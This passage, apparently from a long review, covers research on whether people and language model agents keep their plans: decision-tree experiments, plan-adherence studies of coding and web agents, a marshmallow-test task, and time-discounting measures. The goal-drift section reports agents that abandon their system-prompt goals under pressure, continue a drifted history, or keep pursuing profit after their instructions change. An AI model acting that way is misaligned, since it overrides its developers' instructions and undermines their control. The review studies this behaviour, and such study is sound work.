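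| | Purdue, sums as penalty | Indiana, sums as penalty | Indiana, money only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took the gamble when planning | 62% | 56% | 61% |
| Took the gamble on reaching the end | 67% | 48% | 50% |
| Took the gamble when it stood alone | 66% | 43% | 44% |
| Changed between plan and final choice | 31% | 45% | 37% |
| Changed between two plans | 23% | 31% | 29% |
| Changed between two final choices | 18% | 28% | 20% |

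The rates of change in the table come from sessions with many other problems between the two choices. In all three columns, students changed more often between a plan and a final choice than between two choices of the same form. Across all the experiments, the difference averaged about 8 percentage points and was statistically significant. But well over half of the mismatches between plan and final choice would have happened even if both choices had taken the same form, so counting every mismatch as a broken plan would greatly exaggerate how often students or language models break their plans.

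Memory made a difference too. In some sessions, students stated a plan and later made the final choice in the same tree, and a random draw decided which counted. As a control, they stated the plan for other trees twice, with a similar wait in between. They changed their answer in about 20% of these control cases, compared with roughly 30% when many problems came between the choices. At Indiana, students' final choices differed from their plans 27% of the time, against 19% in the control. At Purdue the rates were 23% and 22%, so there was almost no plan-breaking beyond the control rate.

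Another weakness of the Purdue results is that they would also arise if plans were just noisier than final choices. Those students favoured the gamble in both their plans and their final choices, only slightly less in their plans, and their changes went about equally in both directions. At Indiana, by contrast, 65% of the changes were from a planned gamble to the safe option. When the safe option was $9, 55% planned to gamble but only 38% did so on reaching the end. Noise that pulls the share who gamble towards 50% would not reverse the majority.

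Busemeyer and colleagues explain the reversal with decision field theory, a psychological model in which people give more weight to consequences as they get closer to them. The weight on bad consequences usually rises faster. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the gamble offers an equal chance of a prize worth 10 and a penalty worth −6, and that the safe sum is worth 3. From a distance, a person gives good outcomes a weight of 0.8 and bad ones 0.4. The gamble is then worth 0.5 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.5 × 0.4 × 6 = 2.8, more than 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 for the safe sum. At the choice itself both weights are 1, so the gamble is worth 2 and the safe sum 3. The model predicts the same reversal whether the person has gone through the earlier stages or faces only the last choice, which fits the finding that those two versions gave similar results.

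An earlier win or loss can also lead people to depart from a plan. In *Modeling Dynamic Inconsistency with a Changing Reference Point*, Barkan and Busemeyer gave people a compulsory first gamble and an optional second one. People planned whether to take the second gamble before playing the first, then chose again after seeing the result, and their choices departed from their plans. According to Barkan, Danziger and colleagues in *Framing reference points*, people who depart from their plans after an anticipated win usually reject a gamble they had planned to accept, while those who do so after an anticipated loss usually accept one they had planned to reject. The plans had already taken the win or loss into account. The proposed explanation is that experiencing the result shifts the reference point, the level from which people judge gains and losses.

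Investors behave similarly. Heimer, Iliewa and colleagues, in *Dynamic Inconsistency in Risky Choice*, compared people's plans with their later decisions in brokerage records and in experiments. People planned to keep taking risks after gains and stop after losses, but then stopped early after gains and continued after losses. The brokerage records make it less likely that people break plans only in small laboratory gambles, though investors also receive news that can justify changing a plan.

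### How many people are naive, resolute or sophisticated?

Hey and Lotito tried to sort individuals into the three types without asking for their plans. Fifty students at York chose and bid in 12 decision trees, with prizes of up to £150. The trees came in three sets of four, and each set included a version of McClennen's tree. In these versions, the prizes for a student who stayed in and survived included a sure £30 or a 0.8 chance of £50.

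A student's bid helps identify their type because it reflects what they expect to do later. Naive students value a tree as if they will carry out the best plan, while sophisticated students value it based on what they will actually do. Hey and Lotito fitted a model of each type to every student's 12 choices and 12 bids, allowing for random error, and picked the type that fitted best.

| Best-fitting type | All 50 students | The 28 who clearly departed from expected utility |
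|---|---|---|
| Naive | 25 | 15 |
| Resolute | 20 | 12 |
| Sophisticated | 5 | 1 |

The column for the 28 students is more informative, because people of all three types behave identically if their preferences fit expected utility. The labels are uncertain even in that column. For one student, the fitted models gave a 63% probability of being naive and a 31% probability of being sophisticated. The method also assumes that everyone is one of the three types.

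Hey and Lotito had expected resoluteness to be difficult, so the number of resolute students surprised them. They suspected that the procedure encouraged resoluteness, because students had to spend 15 minutes on each set of trees and could practise as much as they liked. This would have given the students time to work out a strategy and see the benefit of sticking to it.

People show more signs of foresight in other tasks. Georgalos (2016) studied investment choices with unknown probabilities and found that, among people whose choices were sensitive to that uncertainty, most were sophisticated and few were naive or resolute. Heimer and colleagues found that more people accepted a risk when they could commit to their initial strategy. A purely naive person would have no reason to care whether they could commit. The York shares are therefore a poor guide to how common each type is in general,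 and an even poorer guide to what a language model will do.

### "Now or later" questions asked on one day

Many studies of patience ask people whether they would prefer $100 today or $105 next week, and then whether they would prefer $100 in four weeks or $105 in five. People who take the early payment in the first question but wait in the second seem likely to break a plan, because in four weeks they will face the first choice again and may want the money at once. But these studies don't observe that later choice, so the broken plan is only a prediction.

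Halevy observed it, with first-year students in economics tutorials at the University of British Columbia. The students met every week anyway, so collecting a later payment took no extra effort. Each student's choices revealed three amounts:

- **A:** the smallest payment next week that they would accept in place of $100 today.
- **B:** the smallest payment in week 5 that they would accept in place of $100 in week 4, when asked on the same day as A.
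- **C:** the smallest payment in week 5 that they would accept in place of $100 in week 4, when asked in week 4.

If A equals B, the student's preferences are *stationary*, meaning that they depend on the gap between the payments but not on how far away the payments are. If A equals C, the preferences are *time invariant*, meaning that the student answers "now or next week" the same way whenever asked. *Time consistency*, the property closest to plan-keeping, requires B to equal C, because those answers concern the same two payments on the same two dates. Any two of these equalities imply the third. A study that measures only A and B must therefore assume time invariance to draw conclusions about time consistency.

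That assumption failed for many of the 117 students in Halevy's main experiment.

| Amounts | Students | What A and B alone suggest | What happened in week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 41 | Consistent | Same answer |
| A = B, but C differs | 25 | Consistent | Different answer |
| B = C, but A differs | 15 | Inconsistent | Same answer |
| A = C, but B differs | 12 | Inconsistent | Different answer |
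| All different | 24 | Inconsistent | Different answer |

A researcher who relied on questions asked on one day would have misclassified 40 students, about a third. They would have classed 25 of the 61 students who changed their answer as time-consistent, and 15 of the 56 who did not as inconsistent. Some of the changes were tiny, and if differences of a dollar don't count, the share of time-consistent students rises from 48% to 60%.

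People can have sensible reasons for both kinds of error. A student who doubts that the experimenter will pay may want money today, yet be willing to wait from week 4 to week 5 if the experimenter is still paying by then. This student fails stationarity but can still make the same choice when week 4 comes. Schwarz sees some intuitive appeal in time consistency but none in stationarity. Someone can want wine on one day and not on another without disagreeing with their later self about either day.

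In the other direction, a student with stationary preferences may unexpectedly be short of cash in week 4 and take the money at once. This explanation fits some of the changes in Halevy's data. Such students responded to news they had not allowed for, so under the definition of plan-keeping, even a real change between B and C is not always a broken plan.

Asking a language model both questions in one session likewise gives only A and B, however many times the session is repeated. To measure C, an experimenter has to let the scenario reach week 4, keep the model's circumstances as originally expected, and ask again.

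## Whether language model agents carry out their plans

Testing whether a language model agent keeps its plans requires comparing a plan the agent made itself with what it later does, when it has learned nothing unforeseen in between. The closest studies meet only some of these conditions. Some compare an agent's actions with a plan, but the prompt supplied the plan, or the agent discovered new information as it worked. Others record how long an agent keeps waiting for a reward or pursuing a goal, but not what it intended to do.

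### Plans that come from the prompt

In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) analysed 21,120 trajectories, each the full record of a coding agent's attempt to fix a reported bug in real software. They ran four models (GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Devstral-small) in SWE-agent, a program that lets a model read, edit and run code. SWE-agent's standard prompt contains a plan with four phases: find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, patch the code, and validate the patch. The researchers compared this prompt with seven alternatives. One had no plan, and the others removed a phase, added one, changed the order or repeated the plan every five steps.

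Each trajectory's overall score combines three fractions: the share of planned phases that appeared, the share that appeared in the planned order, and a fraction that falls when the agent does things outside the plan. The score is the cube root of their product. This measure is lenient, since an agent that finds the code, patches it and stops has skipped half the plan but still scores 0.63, from fractions of 0.5, 0.5 and 1.

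An agent can also score well without being guided by the plan. When the prompt contained no plan, most Devstral-small trajectories still followed the standard four phases. When the researchers asked for the patch before the reproduction test, the model tended to write the test first anyway, and its order score on the bugs it fixed was 0.75, compared with 0.99 when the prompt kept repeating the usual plan. Much of its apparent plan-following was probably habit. Similarly, in the running example, an agent that plans to take the £14 gamble and then takes it has kept its plan, but this reveals little about whether the plan guided its choice if it would have gambled after the risk anyway.

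Low scores can be just as misleading. When the reproduction phase was removed from the plan, DeepSeek-R1 wrote commands in the wrong format on 349 of the 497 bugs, and the repeated errors eventually ended those attempts. It lost points for the phases it never reached, even though it had not decided to skip them.

Some departures from the plan were sensible. GPT-5 mini often skipped the reproduction test on easier bugs, where the bug report probably contained enough information to find the fault. After allowing for random variation between attempts, the researchers also counted between 4 and 16 bugs per model that the model fixed without a plan but failed to fix with the standard one. They inspected these failures and found that the models had followed the plan, written a faulty test and then kept changing the patch to satisfy it. An agent that drops the plan after discovering that its test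 is wrong is responding to new information.

Every model fixed more bugs when the plan was repeated every five steps. DeepSeek-V3 also followed the plan more closely, so some departures may have happened because the agent lost track of its instructions. The other three models followed the plan about as closely as before. But the plan always came from the prompt, so these results are mostly evidence about how well agents follow instructions.

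### Plans that agents write themselves

Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, came closer to the right test, because their models wrote the plans they were then meant to carry out. Each model chose one of four kinds of plan: a fixed list of steps, a list to revise along the way, a hierarchy of subgoals, or several candidate plans to try. It wrote the plan and then worked one step at a time, with the plan in its context but nothing forcing it to comply. A program checked whether the agent's actions matched every checkable step of the plan in order, allowing extra actions between steps.

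The models were DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B. They did household chores in a text simulation (ALFWorld), used websites (Mind2Web and WebArena) and fixed software bugs (SWE-bench Verified). The table gives the share of trajectories that kept to the plan, as a range across the three models.

| Tasks | All plans | Up to 3 steps | 4–5 steps | 6–7 steps | 8–10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
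| ALFWorld | 22–27% | 53–92% | 37–50% | 5–21% | 0–1% |
| Mind2Web | 28–45% | 62–73% | 25–39% | 13–31% | 9–13% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 12–25% | 33–48% | 13–26% | 4–16% | 6–21% |
| WebArena | 42–68% | 66–85% | 59–69% | 40–64% | 18–52% |

Some of these figures are inconsistent within the paper. Its abstract gives a range of 22–45% for the first three sets of tasks, but its results include the 12% for Gemma on SWE-bench. Its text also gives a higher range for WebArena than its results table does.

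Agents keep longer plans less often, but some of this decline would occur even if they kept every step with the same probability, because longer plans have more steps. On Mind2Web, Qwen kept 32% of plans with four or five steps, 18% with six or seven and 9% with eight to ten. A constant 78% chance of keeping each step would give about 33%, 20% and 11%. Gemma's rate on household chores fell much faster, from 50% for four or five steps to 5% for six or seven, so something besides the number of steps must have contributed.

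The agent may have run out of actions before it finished its plan, rather than abandoned it. Oota and colleagues also tested software that forced the agent to work through its plan. Even then, agents with a hierarchy of subgoals completed the whole plan within the action limit in only 30–41% of household tasks.

The check also counts skipped steps as missing when the agent had a good reason to skip them. Suppose an agent plans to look for a mug in the cupboard and then the sink, but sees one on the table as it enters the room. Going straight to the table is the right response to this new information, but the checker would count two missing steps. Some of the agents had said they would revise their list of steps as they went. When the software enforced the plan, all three models did better on household tasks if they could revise it after each step (55–66% success) than if they had to follow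 the original (52–56%). On SWE-bench, however, two of the three did better with the fixed plan.

People also found it hard to judge whether an agent had kept its plan. Two annotators checked 100 household trajectories, and their agreement was only 0.35 on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. The program agreed with each of them about as well as they agreed with each other.

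Jia, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *What is Your Agent's GPA?*, treat revised plans more generously. In their Goal-Plan-Action framework, several language models judge an agent's record, and one of them scores "plan adherence". If the agent writes a new plan partway through, this judge compares its later actions with the new plan, while a separate judge of plan quality assesses whether the revision was a good response to what prompted it. The adherence judge therefore doesn't penalize sensible revisions, but it can also miss an agent's failure to keep its original plan. The search agent in the opening example could respond to its fifth useless result by writing "search once more" as its new plan, and searching again would then count as adherence.

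Human annotators marked 281 errors in 59 test records from a research agent that made its own plans. Jia and colleagues linked 65 of the errors to plan adherence and 14 to plan quality, though one error could belong to several categories. For this agent, failing to follow plans seems to have been a more common problem than making bad ones. Calculating how often it broke its plans would also require a count of the planned steps it reached. The adherence judge caught 89% of the 65 errors, and about half of its flags matched an error the annotators had marked. Some of the other flags were real errors that the annotators had missed.

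The researchers did not use this judge on two other agents because those agents' records contained no explicit plan. The models may well have had unrecorded intentions, but the judge could not compare those with their actions.

### Waiting for a larger reward

Long tasks can involve unexpected events, so another approach is to offer the agent the same simple choice repeatedly. Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026), in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, adapted the marshmallow test, in which psychologists offered children one treat immediately or a larger reward if they waited. At each of 20 steps, which represented minutes, the agent had to say whether it was waiting or eating its marshmallow. Eating ended the run, and an agent that waited to the end received two marshmallows.

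The researchers ran 84,540 trajectories with eight models, including GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3.1 8B. They report that the models took the early reward in 17.6% of trajectories. Their count of 14,025 early claims is 16.6% of the total, so the 17.6% figure is probably an average over experimental conditions.

Nobody asked the agents what they planned, and the rules allowed them to eat at any time. About 6% ate at the first opportunity, making up roughly a third of the early claims. These agents may have planned all along to eat then, in which case they carried out their plan.

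Later claims are harder to explain that way. An agent that waits at step 5 apparently prefers two marshmallows in 15 minutes to one now. By step 15 the rewards are the same and the remaining wait is shorter, so it has even more reason to wait. An agent that was alone had learned nothing new except the time, although in half of the conditions agents could also see what others had done. Claiming one marshmallow then looks like a change of mind, but it could also be a random slip, since an agent has many chances to slip over 20 steps. A slip rate of about 0.7% per step would be enough to produce all the claims after the first step. However, Llama 3.1 8B and Devstral-Small claimed more often near the end, which a constant slip rate would not explain.

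Most of the temptation also came from the prompts. Many of them gave the agent a persona, such as a child or a senior, and a level of desire for marshmallows. At each step, the odds that an agent still waiting would eat were 8.65 times as high for a child persona as for an adult one, and 5.6 times as high for a senior. Agents told they craved marshmallows had nearly four times the odds of those told they were neutral. When the researchers removed the personas, almost every agent waited to the end.

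An agent told to be a child who craves marshmallows may be playing the part when it eats one. The reasons agents gave just before eating fit this reading. Agents with child personas mostly wrote about impulse or craving (54%), while those with senior personas mostly weighed costs and benefits (64%). Requiring agents to question themselves before deciding raised the odds of eating by about 10%.

The task could test whether an agent keeps to its plan if the agent, already in its role, first said how long it planned to wait. A child persona that planned to eat at once and did so would pass, and one that planned to hold out but ate at step 12 would fail.

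### Holding on to a goal

A goal is less specific than a plan because it doesn't settle what to do at each choice point. An agent can therefore drop a plan because it has found a better way to reach the same goal. But if an agent loses sight of its goal, which researchers call *goal drift*, it is unlikely to carry out the plans that served that goal.

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put agents in charge of a simulated investment fund. In the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, they told each agent either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Over 30 trading quarters, the agent received emails and news articles that favoured the other goal but contained no direct instruction to switch. The researchers tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini.

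The main drift score is how far the share of available money that the agent put into stocks suited to its goal fell below the share it put there when nobody was pressing it to change. If the share falls from 80% to 60%, the score is 0.2. When the prompt only stated the goal, the models ended with scores of 0.51–0.93 if the goal was profit and 0.25–0.37 if it was low emissions. Drift almost disappeared when the prompt added that this was the agent's "one and only goal". Some of the original drift may therefore have been a reasonable reading of vague instructions, since an agent can take emails from angry pension funds as information about what its employer wants.

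In a second version of the experiment, the instructions look more like a plan. They told the agent to pursue profit until the fund reached a certain size, then to switch to cutting emissions and sell its high-emission stocks. The agent had to check the fund's size itself. Reaching the target was not news in the relevant sense, because the instructions had already covered it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet invested correctly after the switch in all 240 runs, even after 64 quarters of seeking profit, although in the hardest runs it sometimes failed to sell all of its old holdings. The other three models drifted more the longer the profit phase lasted. This version tests whether an agent that reaches a foreseen point does what was already decided, which is much of what keeping a plan involves. But the researchers had made that decision, so a failure would again be disobedience.

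Arike and colleagues then looked for the cause of the drift. When they replaced the profit phase with meaningless filler of the same length, most drift scores fell sharply, so distance from the instructions was probably not the main cause. When they replaced the agent's own replies with random sentences, agents drifted more as the number of such replies grew. The researchers propose that agents copy the pattern of their earlier behaviour, but call the evidence only suggestive because most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

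If agents do copy their own earlier actions, they can appear to be keeping a plan when they are only repeating themselves. An agent that has to make the same kind of investment every quarter can succeed by repeating its last move. An agent in the marshmallow task that has written "I wait" ten times may write it again without any plan to reach the end. Plan-keeping is easier to detect when the planned action differs from what the agent has been doing, as it does at the switch.

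*Inherited Goal Drift*, by Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), tested newer models in the same trading simulation, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. Under the same kind of pressure, and with a more explicit prompt, these models hardly drifted over 30 quarters. That result is weaker than it sounds, because Arike and colleagues had advised against using the simulation to compare future models, as it was already too easy for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

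The newer models did worse when Menon and colleagues gave them the record of a run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted from its goal, then let them manage the fund for ten more quarters. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction. Models that reason at length before answering resisted better, but the reasoning versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash still struggled to pursue the right goal. They typically seemed to identify it, so forgetting alone can't explain the failure. When the inherited run included a long profit-or-emissions switch, most models put new money into the right stocks but did not sell the old ones, and only GPT-5.1 consistently recovered within ten quarters.

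The effect depended on the setting. In a simulated emergency room, the agent's assigned goal was to put insured patients first, but it faced pressure to treat the sickest first. Most of the models recovered from GPT-4o mini's history in this setting.

In these experiments, a model that continues GPT-4o mini's investments never made a plan of its own, so it has not broken one. The result is mainly a warning that experimenters can change a model's behaviour by inventing its past, even if they leave its instructions unchanged.

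Another of their experiments shows why persistence alone is a poor measure. After 15 quarters, the researchers changed the goal in the system prompt from profit to low emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. A test that scored agents only on persistence would have given both the highest score, even though they should have switched to the new goal.

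### Money now or later

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested language models with a method that economists use to measure patience. The models chose between $1,000 now and a sum from $500 to $30,000 after a delay of 1 to 60 months. For each delay, the researchers estimated the later sum that the model treated as equal to $1,000 now. If that sum is $2,000 for a one-year delay, the model treats a dollar in a year as worth 50 cents now. The values for all the delays form a discount curve, which shows how the value of money falls as the delay grows.

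Under exponential discounting, money loses the same percentage of its value with each month of delay, while under hyperbolic discounting it loses value steeply at first and then more gradually. GPT-4o's answers fitted a hyperbolic curve closely and an exponential one poorly. Among the models whose answers produced a consistent curve, larger models fitted the hyperbolic curve better.

People often take a hyperbolic discount curve as a sign that someone will break their plans. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model divides the value of a payment by 1 + 0.1*n*, where *n* is the delay in months, and has to choose between $1,000 in 12 months and $1,080 in 13 months. It values the $1,000 at 1,000/2.2, or about $455, and the $1,080 at 1,080/2.3, or about $470, so it plans to wait for the larger payment. If it uses the same formula again after 12 months, the $1,000 is available at once and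 the $1,080 is worth 1,080/1.1, or about $982, so it takes the $1,000. An exponential discounter would not switch, because each extra month of delay reduces the value of a payment by the same percentage.

That prediction assumes time invariance, which here means that the model will use the same formula a year later. The assumption failed for many of Halevy's students. Mazeika and colleagues observed even less than researchers do in a standard one-day study, because every question included an immediate payment and the model never chose between two later ones. A reader therefore has to infer even the example's plan to wait from the curve.

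Measuring patience more carefully on a single date does not solve this problem. In *EconEvals*, Fish, Shephard and colleagues (2026) also measured patience with one-off questions, and separately scored how coherent a model's choices were and how well it handled a similar task with a single clear objective. Most of the recent models did well on both scores, and their measured patience changed little across 36 variants of the prompt, so their answers are evidently not random. But a model could prefer to wait in all 36 variants and still take the early payment when it falls due.

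### The missing measurement

In the running example, these studies do not test what the model plans to choose if it survives the risk and then what it actually chooses if it does, with the amounts and probabilities unchanged.

Zhang and colleagues' broken search tool would allow the same measurement in a more realistic task if the agent decided for itself, before its first search, how many useless results in a row it would accept. If it chose five, a sixth search after five useless results would go against its own decision.

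A mismatch in one run would still not be enough. Researchers would need many runs, and they would need to measure how often the model's answer changes between two plans, a control that Busemeyer and colleagues used with people. They would also need runs in which the model faces the choice after the risk without having planned. The most informative case is a model that usually takes the £8 in those runs but plans to gamble when asked beforehand, because only then do its plan and its fresh preference differ.

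## Ignoring branches that can no longer be reached

An agent with no plan can still choose inconsistently if it is influenced by events that no longer matter. To test for this, an experimenter takes a choice point in a decision tree, along with everything that can still follow it, and poses that piece as a separate problem. Cubitt and colleagues say an agent satisfies branch independence if it picks the same option in the tree and in the separate problem. Cutting version 2 at the choice after the risk leaves version 1, so an agent that satisfies branch independence should gamble equally often in both.

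That definition describes behaviour. Philosophers also defend a principle about what agents ought to do, which *Money-Pump Arguments* calls Decision-Tree Separability. Under this principle, whether an option is rational depends only on the parts of the tree that the agent can still reach. People may not choose as they ought to, so experiments alone can't settle whether the principle is right.

A lot of ordinary planning relies on branch independence. The usual way to solve a decision tree is to work backwards, finding the best option at each final choice point, replacing that point with the option's value, and moving one step earlier. This works only if the best option at a late choice point doesn't depend on the rest of the tree. Developers make a similar assumption when they test a language model agent on an isolated step and expect it to behave the same way in the middle of a long task.

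### Missed outcomes, rejected options and past costs

The past can include choices as well as chance events. In an earlier version of their paper, Cubitt and colleagues point out that, under the principle, a choice does not depend on how many points came before it, whether they were choice points or chance points, or what the agent missed at each.

In version 2, the agent has missed only a chance outcome in which it would have received nothing. Suppose instead that it earlier turned down a sure £9 and must now choose between the £8 and the gamble. If it would normally take the £8 but gambles here because £8 is less than the £9 it refused, the rejected option is influencing its choice. Or suppose it paid a non-refundable £10 to take part, so the £8 would leave it £2 down overall, while winning the gamble would put it £4 up. If it gambles only to come out ahead, it is reacting to a sunk cost,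 because the £10 is gone whichever option it takes.

An agent could ignore chance outcomes that did not occur and still be influenced by sunk costs, so evidence about one behavior is weak evidence about the other.

### When history should matter

History ought to affect a choice when it carries information. Five useless results give the search agent good reason to think its tool is broken, so a fair comparison has to give a fresh copy the same knowledge. Chance events can also be informative if the odds are unknown. In *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, Bradley and Stefánsson think people betting on urns with unknown contents can reasonably change their bets when they learn which urn the ball will come from. In version 2, the agent already knows the odds, so surviving the risk gives it no such information.

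The past can also change what the options yield. An agent that has written nine tenths of a program has only a tenth left to write, so finishing may be worthwhile even if starting from scratch would not be. Similarly, the agent that paid £10 to take part is now £10 poorer, which could make it warier of risk. A fair test would compare it with an agent that lost £10 for some unrelated reason and then faces the plain choice.

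### Machina's argument for counting past risks

Machina argues that we should not expect an agent whose preferences don't fit expected utility to satisfy branch independence.

1. The agent shows the common ratio effect. It prefers the sure £8 in version 1 and the £14 lottery in version 5.
2. Its preferences are therefore not separable: how much one possible result matters to it depends on what else could happen. A 0.2 chance of getting nothing puts it off the gamble when £8 is certain, but a little extra risk matters less when it will probably get nothing anyway.
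3. A risk that the agent has survived still counts, because the agent has borne it.
4. After surviving, the agent should therefore judge each option by the overall lottery that it completes. Gambling completes a 0.2 chance of £14, and taking the sure money completes a 0.25 chance of £8.
5. It prefers the £14 lottery, so it gambles in version 2, although it would take the £8 in version 1.

Step 4 also assumes reduction, since the agent multiplies the probabilities. But the dispute is mostly about whether a past risk still counts. Gul and Lantto (1990), in *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences and Dynamic Choice*, quote Machina's description of such a risk as "gone in the sense of having been consumed", rather than irrelevant. A large lunch is gone once someone has eaten it, but it still affects what they want for dinner.

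Earlier critics argued that agents who violate expected utility will contradict their own plans and can be exploited. Machina replies that these critics assume the agent will disregard a risk once it has passed, even though its preferences were never separable in that way. *Nash Equilibrium with Non-Expected Utility* contrasts Machina's approach with that of Edi Karni and Zvi Safra, who apply the same preferences before and after the risk, so their agents carry out their plans only under certain restrictions. Machina derives the later preferences from the earlier ones by taking into account the risk already borne, so the two always agree.

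The drawback of this solution is that if later preferences always follow from earlier ones, requiring consistency over time no longer rules out any preferences over lotteries, however odd.

### One treat and two children

In Machina's best-known example, a parent has one treat and two children. The parent doesn't mind which child gets the treat, but would rather toss a coin than hand it to either of them. If all that matters is who gets the treat, expected utility theory doesn't allow this preference, because a coin toss between two equally good outcomes is exactly as good as either outcome.

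The parent tosses the coin, and one child wins. The other child points out that the parent prefers tossing a coin to giving the winner the treat outright, and asks for another toss. A parent who considered only what could still happen would have to agree, because the treat and the children are the same as before. The same argument would apply after every toss, so the parent would never hand over the treat. Machina's parent refuses because the losing child has already had a chance.

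Bradley and Stefánsson explain why the refusal is reasonable. If the parent tosses again whenever the first child wins, the second child's overall chance rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, and the first child's falls to 0.25. In their view, a fair chance is a benefit in itself, and a second toss would take some of it from the winner. Another possible reason they mention is that the winner now owns the treat.

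Bradley and Stefánsson then consider a harder case, in which a decision maker can either give a good to one person outright or toss a coin to decide which of two others gets a slightly reduced version of it. Before the toss, spreading the chances more evenly may justify the reduction. Afterwards, giving the full good to the first person looks more efficient. An agent that foresaw this and ignored the past would never toss the coin. Bradley and Stefánsson find that conclusion too pessimistic, since people regularly use coins to treat each other fairly and then stick to the result.

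But fairness may be the only reason the past matters in these cases. Gul and Lantto set the parent example aside because it depends on fairness and an indivisible prize, which they think makes it less relevant to rational choice under uncertainty. In version 2 of the running example, taking the £8 would not violate anyone else's claim. So someone can think the parent is right to refuse a second toss and still see no reason for the survivor to gamble.

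Gul and Lantto's proposal lies between Machina's position and full branch independence. It applies when the lottery the agent liked best at the start is still available at a later choice point, and every other option there was also available at the start. It requires that this lottery still be among the agent's best choices. The agent has no reason to be disappointed, because it can still get what it wanted, or elated, because it has gained no new options.

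They prove that an agent with consistent and continuous preferences that always prefers better prospects follows this rule if and only if its preferences satisfy *betweenness*, which means that if it finds two lotteries equally good, it finds any mixture of them equally good too. The parent violates betweenness by preferring the coin toss. An agent that shows the common ratio effect can satisfy betweenness. The rule allows that agent to gamble in version 2, because a sure £8 was not available before the risk.

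### Writing the past into the outcomes

A defender of expected utility theory can deny that Machina's examples violate it. Hammond's framework allows "£8 after a narrow escape" to be a different outcome from "£8", and "the winner gets the treat after a fair toss" could likewise differ from "the winner gets the treat". Bradley and Stefánsson accept such descriptions, but note that using them may satisfy branch independence only formally while abandoning the idea behind it.

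Sugden (1991), in *Rational Choice*, explains that rewriting the outcomes protects expected utility theory from the counterexample, but the theorem that justified using the theory then no longer applies. The theory derives utilities from choices between gambles, so every outcome must make sense in every gamble the theorist might construct. "£8 after escaping a 0.75 risk of nothing" makes no sense as a prize in a choice that involves no such risk, so the theory can't assign it a utility.

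*Money-Pump Arguments* gives a different reply, which limits how finely outcomes can be described. Two outcomes count as different only if an agent can rationally care about the difference. It argues that an agent can't rationally care about missed opportunities, because they are sunk costs by the time the agent makes its later choice.

Machina's supporters need not accept this last step, since they dispute the claim that a past risk cannot rationally matter. Bradley and Stefánsson think people may reasonably value chances as well as results. Their case is strongest for chances shared between people and weaker for a lone agent that has survived a risk. An experimenter can test whether past risks affect people's choices without settling whether that is rational.

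### The bygones experiment

In their 1998 experiment, Cubitt and colleagues found little sign that closed-off branches affected choices, but the participants showed only a weak common ratio effect. Machina's argument applies only to people whose preferences depart from expected utility, so a convincing test needed participants who clearly showed the effect. Cubitt and colleagues ran another experiment at the University of Nottingham in December 2004, with 377 people, most of them students.

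Each person faced one problem for real money. Some went straight to the choice between £8 and a 0.8 chance of £14. Others first saw eight grey squares on a screen. In one group, six of the squares were losers and each person picked one square. In another, only one square was a loser, but each person had to pick six different squares. Both groups had a 2/8 chance of reaching the choice, since 7/8 × 6/7 × 5/6 × 4/5 × 3/4 × 2/3 = 2/8 for the six picks. Anyone who picked a losing square received nothing for the task.

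The two histories allowed the researchers to compare three predictions:

- **Machina's account.** Survivors who show the common ratio effect should gamble more often than people with no history. The number of picks should make no difference, because the overall chance of surviving was the same.
- **Sticky reference points.** This account assumes that the reference point from which people judge gains and losses adjusts slowly. Before the risk, when people expect to get nothing, the reference point is low. Surviving raises it, but not all the way to where it would be in the plain choice. If someone's shifting reference point also produces the common ratio effect, survivors should again gamble more often. The account does not predict which history has the larger effect.
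- **Mood.** Psychologists have found that people in a good mood tend to be more cautious about serious risks. Surviving should put people in a good mood, and surviving six picks should do so more than surviving one. The most gambling should therefore occur with no history and the least after six picks.

None of the three patterns appeared.

| History | People who took part | People who reached the choice | Took the gamble |
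|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48 | 48 | 27 (56%) |
| One pick | 162 | 50 | 24 (48%) |
| Six picks | 167 | 46 | 24 (52%) |

The differences are not statistically significant. If history had no effect, differences at least this large would occur by chance about 70% of the time. Survivors gambled slightly less often than people with no history, contrary to what Machina's account and the sticky reference point predict. That fits the mood account, but if that account were right, the extra picks should have reduced gambling further, and they didn't.

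The same people did depart from expected utility in a later questionnaire with imaginary prizes. In it, 53% preferred a 0.8 chance of £12 to a sure £8. When both probabilities were divided by 20, 88% preferred the £12 option. Random slips would tend to move the rate towards 50%, so they can't explain this shift. Across two such pairs of questions, 55% of the participants violated expected utility at least once and only in the direction of the common ratio effect. However, halving the probabilities produced no significant change.

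Machina's effect and the mood effect could both have been present and cancelled each other out. Cubitt and colleagues looked for signs of this by asking people to explain their choices. Only 4 of the 144 who had reached the choice mentioned the past, one of whom said, "I was lucky enough to make the choice." The other reasons people gave, such as certainty or the size of the prize, did not differ between the three groups. This makes cancellation less likely, although people may not notice everything that influences them.

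The experiment was too small to rule out a modest effect. Of the 96 survivors combined, 50% gambled, compared with 56% of the 48 people with no history. With groups of this size, a true gap of 25 percentage points would reach statistical significance about four times in five, a gap of 17 points about half the time, and smaller gaps less often. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 24 points less gambling among survivors to about 11 points more.

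That is still informative about Machina's account. If everyone had chosen as it predicts, survivors would have gambled about as often as people choose the riskier of two scaled-down lotteries. That rate was around 88% for similar sums in the questionnaire, and the experiment would almost certainly have detected a rise to that level. If only a quarter of the participants had chosen as the account predicts, the rise would have been about 8 percentage points, which the experiment would probably have missed.

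### Deal or No Deal

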